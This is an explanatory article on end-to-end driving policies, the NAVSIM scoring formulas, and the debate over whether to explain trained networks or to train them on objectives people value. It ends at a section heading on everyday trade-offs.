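# Explaining a learned driving policy or training it on what people value

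## Driving policies, objectives and explanations

A self-driving car needs a procedure for turning sensor data into movement. For decades, engineers built it as a chain of separate modules that detect objects, predict where they will go, plan a path and steer along it. Researchers now increasingly train a single deep neural network to do the whole job, an approach called end-to-end driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces this old idea back to ALVINN, an early neural network for steering, and Nvidia's later DAVE-2.

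Engineers can inspect what each module in a modular driving system passes to the next, but a single network gives them few such intermediate outputs to check. When a car driven by a single network brakes for no visible reason, its makers cannot look up the cause. They can develop ways to explain the trained network, or they can instead work on the objective they train it for and judge the car by whether it meets that objective.

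### What goes in and what comes out

The function that the network computes is the car's driving policy. *NAVSIM* (2024), a public benchmark that much of this research uses to report results, describes a typical task. The policy receives images from eight cameras, a cloud of distance measurements from five laser scanners (LiDAR), up to a second and a half of past frames, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command (left, straight or right). It outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions and headings for the car over the next four seconds. A conventional controller then works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow the trajectory. Some policies output steering and throttle directly instead. Vision-language-action models, which researchers build on language models, can also output reasoning in words.

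The eight cameras alone deliver more than 16 million pixels at each instant. The system turns them into a trajectory using millions or billions of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the outputs score well. No single weight stands for "pedestrian" or "give way", and most weights take part in the response to nearly every scene. Pixels do not express any concept explicitly either, as Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) observe in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*. Even if a company published every weight, and so described its system completely, a reader would still not know why the car braked.

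### Policy, reward and value

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard vocabulary. A policy, written π, assigns to each state of the world a probability for each action the car might take. To say that one policy is better than another, a designer needs a score J for whole policies, and reinforcement learning builds that score from small pieces. A reward function R grades each step of a drive. The rewards along one drive τ add up to its return G, and the score of the policy is the return it earns on average:

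$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[G(\tau)\big], \qquad G(\tau) = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here s stands for a state and a for an action, and the average runs over starting situations and over everything uncertain that follows.

Many training methods count distant rewards for less. They multiply the reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function is then the total future reward expected from a given situation:

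$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

A car closing fast on a stopped lorry is in a low-value state even though nothing bad has happened yet. The discount factor γ also expresses a priority, because it sets how much later outcomes count relative to immediate ones. With ten decisions a second and γ at 0.99, a collision ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as one happening now. If J uses the same discounting, it is the average of V over the situations in which drives begin.

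In the debate about explanation, people use "value function" more loosely than this exact meaning, for the whole objective, which is whatever quantity the policy is trained to raise or lower. This loose usage has precedent, since Knox and colleagues show that neighbouring fields call the same total a return, a utility or a negative cost. Xu and colleagues use V(s) for something unrelated, the worth of a traffic scenario as training material.

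A human-relevant value function, in the loose sense, is an objective whose terms and trade-offs match what people want from driving. Knox and colleagues name many such terms: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. They add that how much weight each person's interests should get depends on the region and the vehicle.

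### The two stages of training

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the usual recipe. Imitation learning comes first. Engineers collect N recorded observations o, each paired with what a human expert did next, y, and adjust the network's weights θ to make its outputs resemble the expert's:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{IL}}\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

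The loss 𝓛 measures the mismatch, often as the distance between the planned and the driven path. It has no explicit term for collisions or red lights. Human priorities enter only through the choice of drivers and recordings and through how the loss measures the mismatch, so many of them are left out. For example, two trajectories can be equally far from the expert's even if one of them brakes hard for no reason. Small errors also accumulate, because a car that drifts slightly from the lane centre encounters views that the expert never recorded and has little to copy.

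Post-training then refines the imitation-trained policy with some further signal. When the signal is a reward, the problem takes roughly this form:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big] - \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

R(τ) is now the reward for a whole sampled behaviour, and Ω grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the one learned by imitation. Priorities enter through the reward's terms and their weights, and also through λ, which limits how far the stated priorities can move the policy away from the recorded driving.

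Other signals give people different ways to influence the policy. In distillation, the policy learns from a stronger one, so someone has to choose this teacher and the situations in which it gives advice. In preference learning, the policy learns from judgements that one trajectory is better than another. A person may make these judgements, but Yang and colleagues also describe systems that get them from a vision-language model or a rule-based safety score, and one that takes its comparisons from moments when a human driver took over. Finally, a separate scorer can pick among several candidate trajectories while the car is driving, without changing the policy's weights.

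Real systems do not separate the stages cleanly. In *Hydra-MDP++*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) grouped 700,000 recorded trajectories into a fixed set of candidates. They simulated every candidate in every training scene and graded it by rule for collisions, progress and similar qualities. Their network learns to predict both how close each candidate is to what the human did and what grades it would earn, and the car takes the candidate with the best combination of the two. A grid search over the weights set the balance between copying people and obeying rules.

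### What counts as an explanation

Zablocki and colleagues use a definition from the legal and technical literature, under which an explanation describes, in terms a human can follow, how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases led to different decisions.

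A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's decision produced without redesigning the model, such as a map of the image regions that most affected the output. A model is interpretable by design if its builders made some step of its decision readable to a person. The menu-based planner of Li and colleagues is partly interpretable by design because it predicts a collision grade and a progress grade for every candidate, but it does not show how the network derived those grades from the pixels.

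An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. A readable intermediate step is faithful for the part of the process it covers, provided the decision depends on it. Post hoc explanations have no such guarantee, and Zablocki and colleagues warn that developers may choose or tune them to be persuasive. In the same survey, they argue that people want explanations partly because training objectives are flawed stand-ins for good driving, so a low loss does not establish that the car can drive. If they are right, demand for explanations should fall as objectives improve, though it may never disappear.

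### An objective in use: PDMS and EPDMS

NAVSIM's score shows what a written-down driving objective looks like. Its makers borrowed it from a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model, and so it bears the name Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user and to ½ if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is the car's progress as a fraction of the distance the rule-based planner could safely have covered with perfect knowledge of the scene. TTC is 0 if the car is ever within a set time of a collision at its current speed and heading. C depends on whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within comfort limits.

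A car that covers 80% of the possible distance, keeps its margins and rides smoothly scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If it clips a traffic cone, the score halves, and if it hits a cyclist, the score is 0 regardless of the rest of the drive. Breaking the comfort limits lowers the score by 2/12, as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress. That trade-off depends on weights someone chose. *NAVSIM* takes them from the planner and an earlier competition, and reports that equal weights would have left the top three entries of its 2024 challenge in the same order.

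Human drivers score 94.8 out of 100 on the main test set. They lose almost all of the missing points on progress, where they average 87.5 relative to a planner that knows everything about the scene. Their overall score is slightly inflated because the benchmark excludes scenes in which the recorded human scored below 80. Policies now score about the same as people. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports up to 94.6 for its camera-only planner, DrivoR. Yang and colleagues list one policy at 94.9 and regard the benchmark as close to saturated, with differences between methods too small to interpret.

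The formula also left things out. Li and colleagues noticed that planners trained towards it broke traffic rules, strayed from the lane centre and wavered between successive plans, so they added terms for these faults. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, adopted the longer list for NAVSIM v2 as the Extended PDM Score, EPDMS:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \prod_{m \in \{\text{NC, DAC, DDC, TLC}\}} f_m \;\times\; \frac{\sum_{m \in \{\text{EP, TTC, LK, HC, EC}\}} w_m f_m}{\sum_{m \in \{\text{EP, TTC, LK, HC, EC}\}} w_m}$$

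| Term | What it checks | In PDMS | In EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | No at-fault collision | multiplier | multiplier |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | multiplier | multiplier |
| DDC | Driving in the legal direction | absent | multiplier |
| TLC | Stopping at red lights | absent | multiplier |
| EP | Progress along the route | weight 5 | weight 5 |
| TTC | Time to collision | weight 5 | weight 5 |
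| C | Comfort of the planned motion | weight 2 | replaced by HC and EC |
| LK | Keeping to the lane | absent | weight 2 |
| HC | Comfort, including the motion just before | absent | weight 2 |
| EC | Consistency of successive plans | absent | weight 2 |

The symbol f marks a filter. In *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), a filtered term is set to 1 if the recorded human broke the same rule in the same scene, and otherwise equals the policy's own score. A policy is therefore not penalized for crossing into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle if the human did so too. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can excuse real faults, because human driving is not a perfect standard. The filter also makes published scores harder to compare. *DriveFuture* (2026) has to report two versions of EPDMS because some published scores predate a correction to the filter.

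These scores also serve as training rewards. Yang and colleagues describe policies trained with PDMS or EPDMS directly as the reward, and *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the PDM score both to construct rewards and to evaluate the result. A higher score after such training shows that the optimisation worked, but finding out whether the driving improved in ways the formula omits requires a different test.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

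In a closed-loop test, unlike an open-loop one, the car's actions change what it meets next. The oldest kind of open-loop test measures how far the planned path lies from the human's, which can be badly misleading. On nuScenes, another widely used set of recordings, policies reached state-of-the-art results using only the car's own past motion, with no input about the road.

NAVSIM v1 improves on this by simulating the planned trajectory and grading the result. The policy plans once, at the first frame, and the simulator holds that plan fixed for four seconds while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. The only feedback is between the simulated vehicle and the controller that keeps it on the plan. *FlowR2A* calls this procedure closed-loop, which is too generous, because the policy never responds to the results of its own choices and the other vehicles never react to the simulated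 one. *S2Planner* (2026) describes PDMS as a measure of one proposed trajectory under a fixed future, and *NAVSIM* itself cautions that a high PDMS need not mean a high closed-loop score.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in which simulated traffic reacts to the car over 220 short routes. For the eight methods with both figures, the two rankings agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Plain distance from the human path, checked on seven methods, did not predict closed-loop results. Eight methods is a small sample, and some ranked differently on the two tests. A planner called SafeDrive came third by PDMS on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution and penalties for slow driving,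 but their own figures fit that explanation poorly. The protocol behind the closed-loop results reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that moved ahead of it on Bench2Drive.

NAVSIM v2 moves partway towards closed-loop testing. After grading the first four seconds, it shows the policy computer-generated views from positions near where its first plan would have ended and grades the new plans, giving most weight to the positions nearest that endpoint. It then multiplies the scores from the two stages. Cao and colleagues found that the displaced views make the test harder. One planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on generated images of the same scenes, so rendering had little effect on its score, but it scored 44.2 on the displaced views. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop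 simulator scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. Cao and colleagues do not claim a similar link to performance on real roads.

### The question and where people part

People disagree about whether engineers and regulators should focus on explaining a driving policy whose decisions nobody can read from its weights, or on making sure its training rewarded what people care about. An intermediate proposal keeps the focus on the objective but would require a value function that people can read. Much of the disagreement is about four issues.

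One question is whether anyone can get the objective right. PDMS did not account for red lights until researchers saw its planners run them, and nobody knows how many similar gaps remain in its successor.

Even if the objective is sound, the policy may not pursue it. A network can earn high rewards in training by relying on a cue that happened to correlate with good driving there, and then fail in situations where that correlation doesn't hold.

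People also disagree about whether explanations are accurate and useful. An explanation that misrepresents how the policy makes decisions could leave engineers worse off than having no explanation, and even an accurate one might not help them build a better car.

Passengers need explanations of a driving policy to decide whether to trust the car, engineers need them to find faults, and courts need them to assign liability after a crash. Evidence that satisfies one of these groups may be useless to another.

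## The case for explaining the trained policy

Zablocki and colleagues argue that explanations are a way to check whether a network has learned to drive, since designers choose its objective by hand and hope that it will learn driving as a by-product of optimising for that objective. The systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) concludes that explainable AI is fundamental to meeting the requirements that driving places on an AI system, and lists five ways it can help: models that are interpretable by design, simpler models that stand in for the original, monitoring, explanations produced alongside the decision, and validation. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) notes that researchers have pursued explanations mainly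 to win public trust, and argues that explanations can also make the cars safer.

Four arguments support the view. Two concern how little a test score proves, one concerns repair, and one concerns the cost of starting again.

### Scores and untested situations

Zablocki and colleagues, drawing on the machine-learning researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, argue that training objectives are flawed stand-ins for good driving. The same is true of test scores. Zablocki and colleagues add that road conditions change over time and that the car's own actions change what it meets next, so real driving is not a random sample of the recordings.

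The history of PDMS fits this argument, since planners scored well on it while running red lights. But researchers found that fault by looking at what the planners did, without having to explain why they did it. The argument is also strongest for policies trained purely by imitation, the kind Zablocki and colleagues surveyed. A reward that penalizes collisions and running red lights leaves a smaller gap than an imitation loss does, but doesn't eliminate it.

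Even with a perfect measure, no test programme can include every situation a car may meet, and Zablocki and colleagues offer explanation as the fallback. Whether good behaviour in tested scenes will carry over to untested ones depends on what produced it. Suppose two policies stop at every red light in a test, but one responds to the light itself and the other to the brake lights of the car ahead. If there is always a car ahead, they get the same score, and we can tell them apart only by finding out what makes each one stop.

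Most explanations, however, cover one decision in one scene, so they have the same coverage problem as tests. An engineer who learns that the policy responded to the lamp in one scene still has to assume that it will do so in others. Global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour in general, would address this problem better. Zablocki and colleagues found only one example in the driving literature of their time, a method that measured how many of a network's neurons a set of test images activated.

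### Finding the fault and keeping the policy

Engineers usually repair a driving policy by sorting its test results by type of situation, finding the types it handles badly, adding more examples of them to the training data and training again. Zablocki and colleagues warn that some errors can persist however many examples engineers add. Engineers then need to know what inside the network is producing those errors.

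Atakishiyev and colleagues illustrate the point with an experiment by researchers at the security company McAfee, who put a black sticker across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. A Tesla Model S read the limit as 85 and accelerated. A passenger who had not noticed the sticker would not have known why. If the car had announced that it was accelerating because the limit was 85, the passenger could have intervened. A log of such messages would also have led engineers to the misread sign.

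The Tesla example supports keeping readable steps inside the system at least as much as it supports post hoc explanation of a system that has none. The car's display showed the number it had read because the car had a separate step for reading signs. A network that turns pixels directly into a trajectory may never produce such a number.

The last argument is that the policy already exists. Post hoc methods work on networks whose designers never thought about explanation, and as Zablocki and colleagues point out, they don't reduce predictive performance, because they leave the weights alone. Redesigning the network might. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, a talk on more recent methods, lists lower driving accuracy as a risk of models that explain themselves. Retraining also takes data and computing time, and the new policy needs a fresh round of safety tests because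 it may fail where the old one did not. This argument matters little to a company that retrains its policy every few weeks, but it could matter a great deal to one with a fixed, approved policy in thousands of cars.

### One decision, several possible causes

Suppose a car is approaching a junction where its route turns right. A delivery van has stopped in the car's lane just before the junction, with its hazard lights flashing. The traffic light is red, and the car brakes.

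The policy may have responded to the van's position, its hazard lights, the red light or the instruction to turn right. All four would produce much the same trajectory here, and each would get full marks on a benchmark. On the next street, the trajectories would differ. A policy that responds to hazard lights may drive into a van that has none on, and one that slows only for junctions may not slow for a van halfway along the block. An explanation is useful here if it can distinguish between these causes.

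### Saliency maps and attention maps

A saliency map shows which parts of the image most influenced the output. One family of methods works from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients, a common version, starts from a blank baseline image x′ and fades in the real image x, adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

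F is a single number computed from the network's output, such as the planned speed two seconds ahead, and i indexes the input values. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between F on the real image and F on the blank image.

*TuringPAI* (2026) applies this method to planned trajectories over seven camera views and compares two versions of the same driving model on a left turn by day and another by night. In one front view, the more efficient version's map highlights a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, who is less apparent in the other version's map. The paper presents this only as a possible extra cue. It also notes that researchers have used such maps less to test vision-language-action models.

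Other methods cover part of the image and measure how the output changes. Nvidia's engineers ran a similar test on PilotNet, an early steering network. Their saliency maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars. Shifting only the highlighted regions sideways changed the steering significantly, while shifting everything else hardly changed it. This test shows that the highlighted regions affected the steering, which the maps alone could not show.

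Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, extended the approach to planners that take six camera images and output a whole trajectory. They used three published planners and left their weights unchanged. Their method cuts the images into small regions V and looks for a set S that passes two tests. If the planner sees only S, with the rest blanked out, its trajectory should stay close to the original ŷ. If it sees everything except S, its trajectory should move far away:

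$$F(S) = -\lambda_{\text{suf}}\,\big\|\hat{y}(S) - \hat{y}\big\|_2 + \lambda_{\text{nec}}\,\big\|\hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y}\big\|_2$$

Passing only one test can be misleading, because redundant background may be enough to reproduce the trajectory without being needed for it, and blanking out almost any large region may disturb the planner. Trying every combination of regions would take far too long, so the search first ranks groups of neighbouring regions and then ranks the regions within each group. Each region's brightness on the map is the amount it adds to F.

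The group then asked whether the shape of the map could warn of a bad plan. They measured how concentrated it was overall, how tightly it clustered within each camera's view and how unevenly it was spread across the six cameras. Given one plan that collided with an obstacle and one that did not, they could use these three numbers to pick out the collision about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Using simple facts about the scene instead, such as the number of visible objects, gave between 55% and 64%, so the maps carry some information about danger beyond how busy the road is. The link with trajectory error was weaker, at a rank correlation of about 0.30. The tests were open-loop, on nuScenes, so a collision means that the planned path overlapped an obstacle in a recording. An engineer warned this way would still have to work out what is wrong with the plan.

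Attention maps look similar but come from inside the network. A network with an attention mechanism gives each image region i a weight α, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum of the regions' features:

$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i\, x_i$$

A region with zero weight on a driving network's attention map cannot affect the network's later computation, but a region with a high weight does not necessarily affect it. Zablocki and colleagues describe work in which Jinkyu Kim and John Canny masked each high-weight patch, measured whether the network's predictions got worse, and discarded about 60% of the patches as spurious. Attention maps are available only for policies whose builders included attention from the start.

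In the van scene, either kind of map would probably be bright on the back of the van and perhaps on the traffic light. The map would reveal a policy that ignored the van altogether, but it would not show which property of the van mattered, because the hazard lights and the doors are in the same patch of the image. Brightness on the traffic light would not show whether the policy had detected that it was red. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) makes a related distinction inside the network, between features present in a scene and features that matter for the decision.

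An image map also omits inputs that are not in the image, such as the instruction to turn right or the car's current speed. These inputs can matter a great deal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a small single-camera planner using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features. When they paired images with different route instructions and past motion, the image accounted for only about a third of the variation in those features, even counting its combined effects with the other inputs.

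### Counterfactual images

A saliency map answers the question "where?". A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. The idea is easiest to see outside driving: a bank's model refuses a loan, and the applicant learns that an extra $500 a month in salary and three months of prompt card payments would have reversed the refusal. In a standard formulation, the method searches for an altered input x′ that brings the model's output f(x′) close to the desired alternative y′ while staying close to the original x:

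$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'}\; d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x'),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d_{\text{in}}(x',\, x)$$

The two distances d measure how far apart two outputs or two inputs are, and λ sets how much the size of the change counts.

When this search is run on photographs, the smallest change that flips a network's output is usually a faint pattern of noise that no person can see, which explains nothing about vans or traffic lights. Researchers therefore restrict the search to realistic images, using a second network that generates street scenes. STEEX, one such method, keeps the layout of a scene fixed and changes only the appearance of each region. A user can confine the changes to one region, such as the traffic light. Zablocki and colleagues note that the driving model STEEX explained was highly simplified. It took one front camera image and output only "stop" or "move forward".

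In the van example, an engineer might ask what would have to be different for the car to keep going. The engineer can separate three of the possible causes by editing the image to turn off the hazard lights, change the traffic light to green or delete the van, which no saliency map could do. If the car still brakes when the light is green but stops braking when the van is deleted, the van was responsible. The turn instruction is even easier to test, because the engineer can change it without editing the image.

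Editing the scene also creates problems. STEEX could change the van's lights but could not remove the van. A tool that does remove it has to fill in whatever was behind it, and an empty road and a pedestrian on the crossing would lead to different decisions. Edited scenes also have to be consistent, as Zablocki and colleagues point out. If the light turns green, the crossing traffic should stop, and an image in which it keeps moving may affect the policy's decision for reasons unrelated to the light. Finally, a decision can have several correct counterfactuals. Removing the van might let the car proceed, and so might clearing the oncoming lane so that the car can go around the van. A developer who shows only one of these has chosen which explanation to present.

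The best evidence that explanations help people find faults comes from this family of methods. Zablocki reports a study of 40 people who tried to work out how a classifier judged whether a car could turn right. Unknown to them, the classifier was flawed, because obstacles on the left of the road influenced its answer as well as those on the right. The twenty who worked without explanations correctly predicted its answers on new images 52% of the time, and none found the flaw. The twenty who saw counterfactual images predicted 70% correctly, and 65% of that group found the flaw.

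A later method called GIFT turns many such images into a general description of the model. It generates counterfactuals for a range of scenes, has a vision-language model list what changed in each, and has a language model propose common factors, such as dense traffic in the left lane or a wet road. It then tests each proposed factor by adding or removing it in new images and measuring how often the classifier's answer changes. Zablocki reports that with GIFT's explanations, detection of the flaw rose to 100%. The result supports the argument about repair, but the model gave yes-or-no answers and didn't plan trajectories, and the people in the study only had to find the flaw, not fix it.

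*ExceptionDrive* (2026) applies similar edits to full planners, adding hazards to real driving scenes and comparing each planner's trajectory before and after. Some planners kept almost the same trajectory and drove straight into the hazard. Some reacted but moved the wrong way or not far enough, and others avoided the hazard but left too little room. One of the three planners in these examples was DrivoR, the camera-only planner that scores about as well as human drivers on NAVSIM. These edits work in the opposite direction from STEEX, since the researchers choose the change and observe the response. The benchmark is therefore partly a test and partly an explanation, because a trajectory that does not change when a hazard appears is evidence that the policy is not responding to that hazard.

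### Explanations in words

Passengers are unlikely to study heat maps. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a system trained to explain its actions in sentences. It uses a distinction still current in the field between introspective explanations, which draw on the internal state that produced the decision, and rationalisations, which give a reason that would justify the action in that scene. Kim and colleagues argue that a rationalisation may help people accept the car but does less to help them understand what caused its behaviour.

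To train the system to give reasons, Kim and colleagues built a dataset called BDD-X from 6,984 dashcam videos, about 77 hours of people driving. Paid annotators who knew US traffic rules imagined themselves as driving instructors. For each of more than 26,000 actions, they wrote what the driver did ("the car slows down") and, separately, why. The annotators were watching strangers drive, so every reason in the dataset is itself a rationalisation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody can obtain a true record of what a driving network was "thinking".

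Their driving network used an attention map, and they trained it first and then froze it. A second network read the predicted acceleration and change of course along with features from the video, and wrote the sentence. To make the sentences introspective, they tied the writer's attention to the driver's. In the strict version, the writer used the driver's attention map directly. In the looser version, it had its own map αʲ and paid a penalty for straying from the driver's map αᶜ:

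$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\alpha^{c}_t \,\|\, \alpha^{j}_t\big)$$

D_KL measures how much two distributions differ. Without either constraint, the writer could look wherever it liked, and it produced rationalisations.

One of their examples closely resembles the van scene. A car slows down behind another vehicle, and the driving network's attention is on that vehicle. The introspective versions generated reasons such as "because the car in front is moving slowly". The unconstrained version missed the vehicle and generated "because it's turning to the right". A passenger near a junction would find either explanation reasonable.

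The human ratings from this experiment therefore show little, because judges can tell whether a reason suits the scene but not whether it was the policy's reason. Three judges rated the explanations for each of 250 clips, and a majority accepted 66.0% from the looser introspective version, 64.0% of the rationalisations and 62.4% from the strict version. The top two differed by only five clips, and the strict version, which is most closely tied to the driving network, came last.

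Making the attention maps easier to read also reduced the driving network's accuracy. Kim and colleagues could make the maps sparser by adding a term to the network's loss. The setting that produced the sentences most similar to human ones raised the average error in predicted acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s². Post hoc methods avoid this kind of drop in accuracy, which was modest here.

For the stopped van, an introspective system would probably produce the sentence "The car is braking because the vehicle in front has stopped." This is quick to read and names a cause, whereas an attention map only shows a location. But it leaves out the red light, the turn instruction and how much each contributed. Aligning the explanation model's attention map with the policy's makes both models attend to the same places, but does not ensure that the explanation describes the property that mattered. If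 the policy was responding to the van's hazard lights, the explanation model would attend to the same part of the van but might still give the van having stopped as the reason, because that is what instructors say.

Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, replace free-form sentences with a checklist of 4 actions and 21 reasons. They argue that earlier checklist systems predicted reasons without using the network's chosen action, so they feed the predicted actions into the part of the model that predicts reasons. They also introduce a score that gives credit only when both the action and the reason match the human labels. Their model scores 48.7%, against 46.2% for an earlier system. For one image, it correctly predicts a right turn but gives the absence of a lane on the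 right as the reason.

On this checklist, the van would come under "obstacle: car", perhaps with "traffic light" ticked too. Because the categories are fixed, anyone can count the model's errors, which cluster in the rare cases. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, the model scores 0.80 for traffic lights, which appear in thousands of training images, but 0.11 for riders, who appear in 233. It scores 0 for obstacles other than cars, people and riders. An engineer would most want a reliable reason in these rare cases. A match with the human label shows only that the model gave the reason a person would have given.

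### Training a network to be easier to explain

Hosseini Azad and colleagues train actions and reasons together, so their model is no longer a finished policy that someone explains afterwards. Other researchers have moved the same way, by changing the training so that the usual maps become more informative. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, start from TCP, a driving network that uses a single front camera and learns by imitation in the CARLA simulator. Inside it, a stack of feature maps records where in the image various learned patterns appear. In the original network, many of these maps respond to the same places. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn add a loss that pushes them apart:

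$$\hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(m^{l}_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(m^{l}_{i'j'})}\cdot\frac{\bar f_l}{\max_c \bar f_c}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j}\,\max_{l}\; \hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}$$

Here m is the activity of map l at position (i, j). The first fraction rescales each map so that its values add up to 1 across the image, and the second shrinks maps that are less active on average. At each position, only the strongest map counts toward the sum. For ten equally active maps, the sum is about 1 if they all peak at the same spot and approaches 10 if they peak at ten different spots. The minus sign makes training favour a larger sum, so each map tends to settle on its own small part of the scene.

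After retraining, the network's driving score on a set of simulated routes rose from 53.1 to 61.9 out of 100, and it ran a quarter as many red lights per kilometre. On CARLA's public leaderboard it came fourth of 31 entries, with the highest route completion, though it lost more points for infractions than the three entries above it. On the first set of routes, stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14 per kilometre. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this rise to stop signs painted on the road, which become visible late, and to the original network often moving so slowly that it happened to satisfy the simulator's rule for stopping.

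The evidence that the network became more interpretable is mixed. In one simulated town, its saliency maps covered 30% of the area of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights, up from 9%. But only about 2% of the highlighted area fell on those objects, both before and after. This suggests that the highlighted area also grew, so part of the improvement may come from highlighting more of the picture. In the van scene, the new maps would be more likely to highlight the van and the traffic light, along with many other parts of the picture.

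Mirzaie and Rosenhahn report that better interpretability came with fewer infractions. The same loss term changed both, so their experiment cannot show that one caused the other. More varied features might improve a network's driving whether or not anyone uses its maps to interpret it. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that making a network more readable always worsens its performance. Their method requires retraining the network, so it cannot help explain a policy that is already on the road. Concept-based planners, which pass the decision through features with human names, require a larger redesign.

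## The case for training on what people care about

An explanation can show why a policy made a decision, but someone still has to judge whether the decision was a good one. Suppose an engineer learns that a car stayed behind a parked van because there was a slight chance of oncoming traffic. She then has to decide how small that chance should be before the car pulls out. This is a question of priorities, and a learned policy gets its priorities from its training. People who favour working on the objective therefore conclude that companies and regulators should put most of their effort into deciding what cars should achieve, training them to achieve it and measuring whether they do.

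### Deciding what to optimise

David Weinberger, an author and senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made this case in the January 2018 *Wired* article *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*. He also posted a longer version on Medium, which Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* quotes at length.

Weinberger begins by contrasting models that people build by hand with models that a machine learns from data. Someone building a model by hand has to limit it to as many variables as a human mind can handle. A learned model has no such limit, and it may predict well because it combines more factors than anyone could follow. If we insist that it be simple enough to explain, we may lose the accuracy that made it worth using.

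Weinberger then argues that society can control a system nobody can follow by deciding what it should optimise, rather than by analysing individual errors. Regulators and the public can debate whether a self-driving car should favour speed or safety, or whether it should save one person if two others would die as a result, without knowing how a neural network works. Once they agree, companies can optimise for what they chose. Because no system will be perfect, he would judge a car by how the whole system performs, not by whether someone can explain each mistake.

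His claim that explanation reduces performance is weaker than his proposal for control. It applies only when engineers replace or redesign a network, and even then the results of Kim and colleagues conflict with those of Mirzaie and Rosenhahn.

Training a driving policy on what people value would still make sense if explanations took no effort to produce, because it lets more people take part in deciding how cars should drive. Few city councillors could usefully debate a saliency map, but they can debate whether cars should give cyclists more room if that makes journeys slower.

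In the Berkman Klein Center's *How Technology Affects Our Ideas* (2019), Weinberger calls transparency "a tool, not an end in itself" and accepts that people will sometimes want AI to be understandable. Quartz gives the loss of a satellite as a case where engineers need to know what caused a particular failure, and considers his proposal better suited to public-facing products. Weinberger has since gone further in defending inexplicable AI. His talk *Knowing without Understanding* (2023) is subtitled "A Defense of Inexplicable AI", and he argues in an essay for the journal *Sociologica* that the world itself is the ultimate black box. That argument does not help anyone decide whether a particular car is safe, even if he is right about the world.

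Stating objectives openly is also politically risky. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, point out that it may expose trade-offs that had been implicit and obscured. Human drivers trade safety against time on every journey without writing down how much of one they give up for the other. If a manufacturer writes this down, journalists and courts can examine it, so manufacturers have a reason to keep their objectives vague, and Weinberger's proposal works only if someone prevents them from doing so.

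### Everyday trade-offs and the trolley problem

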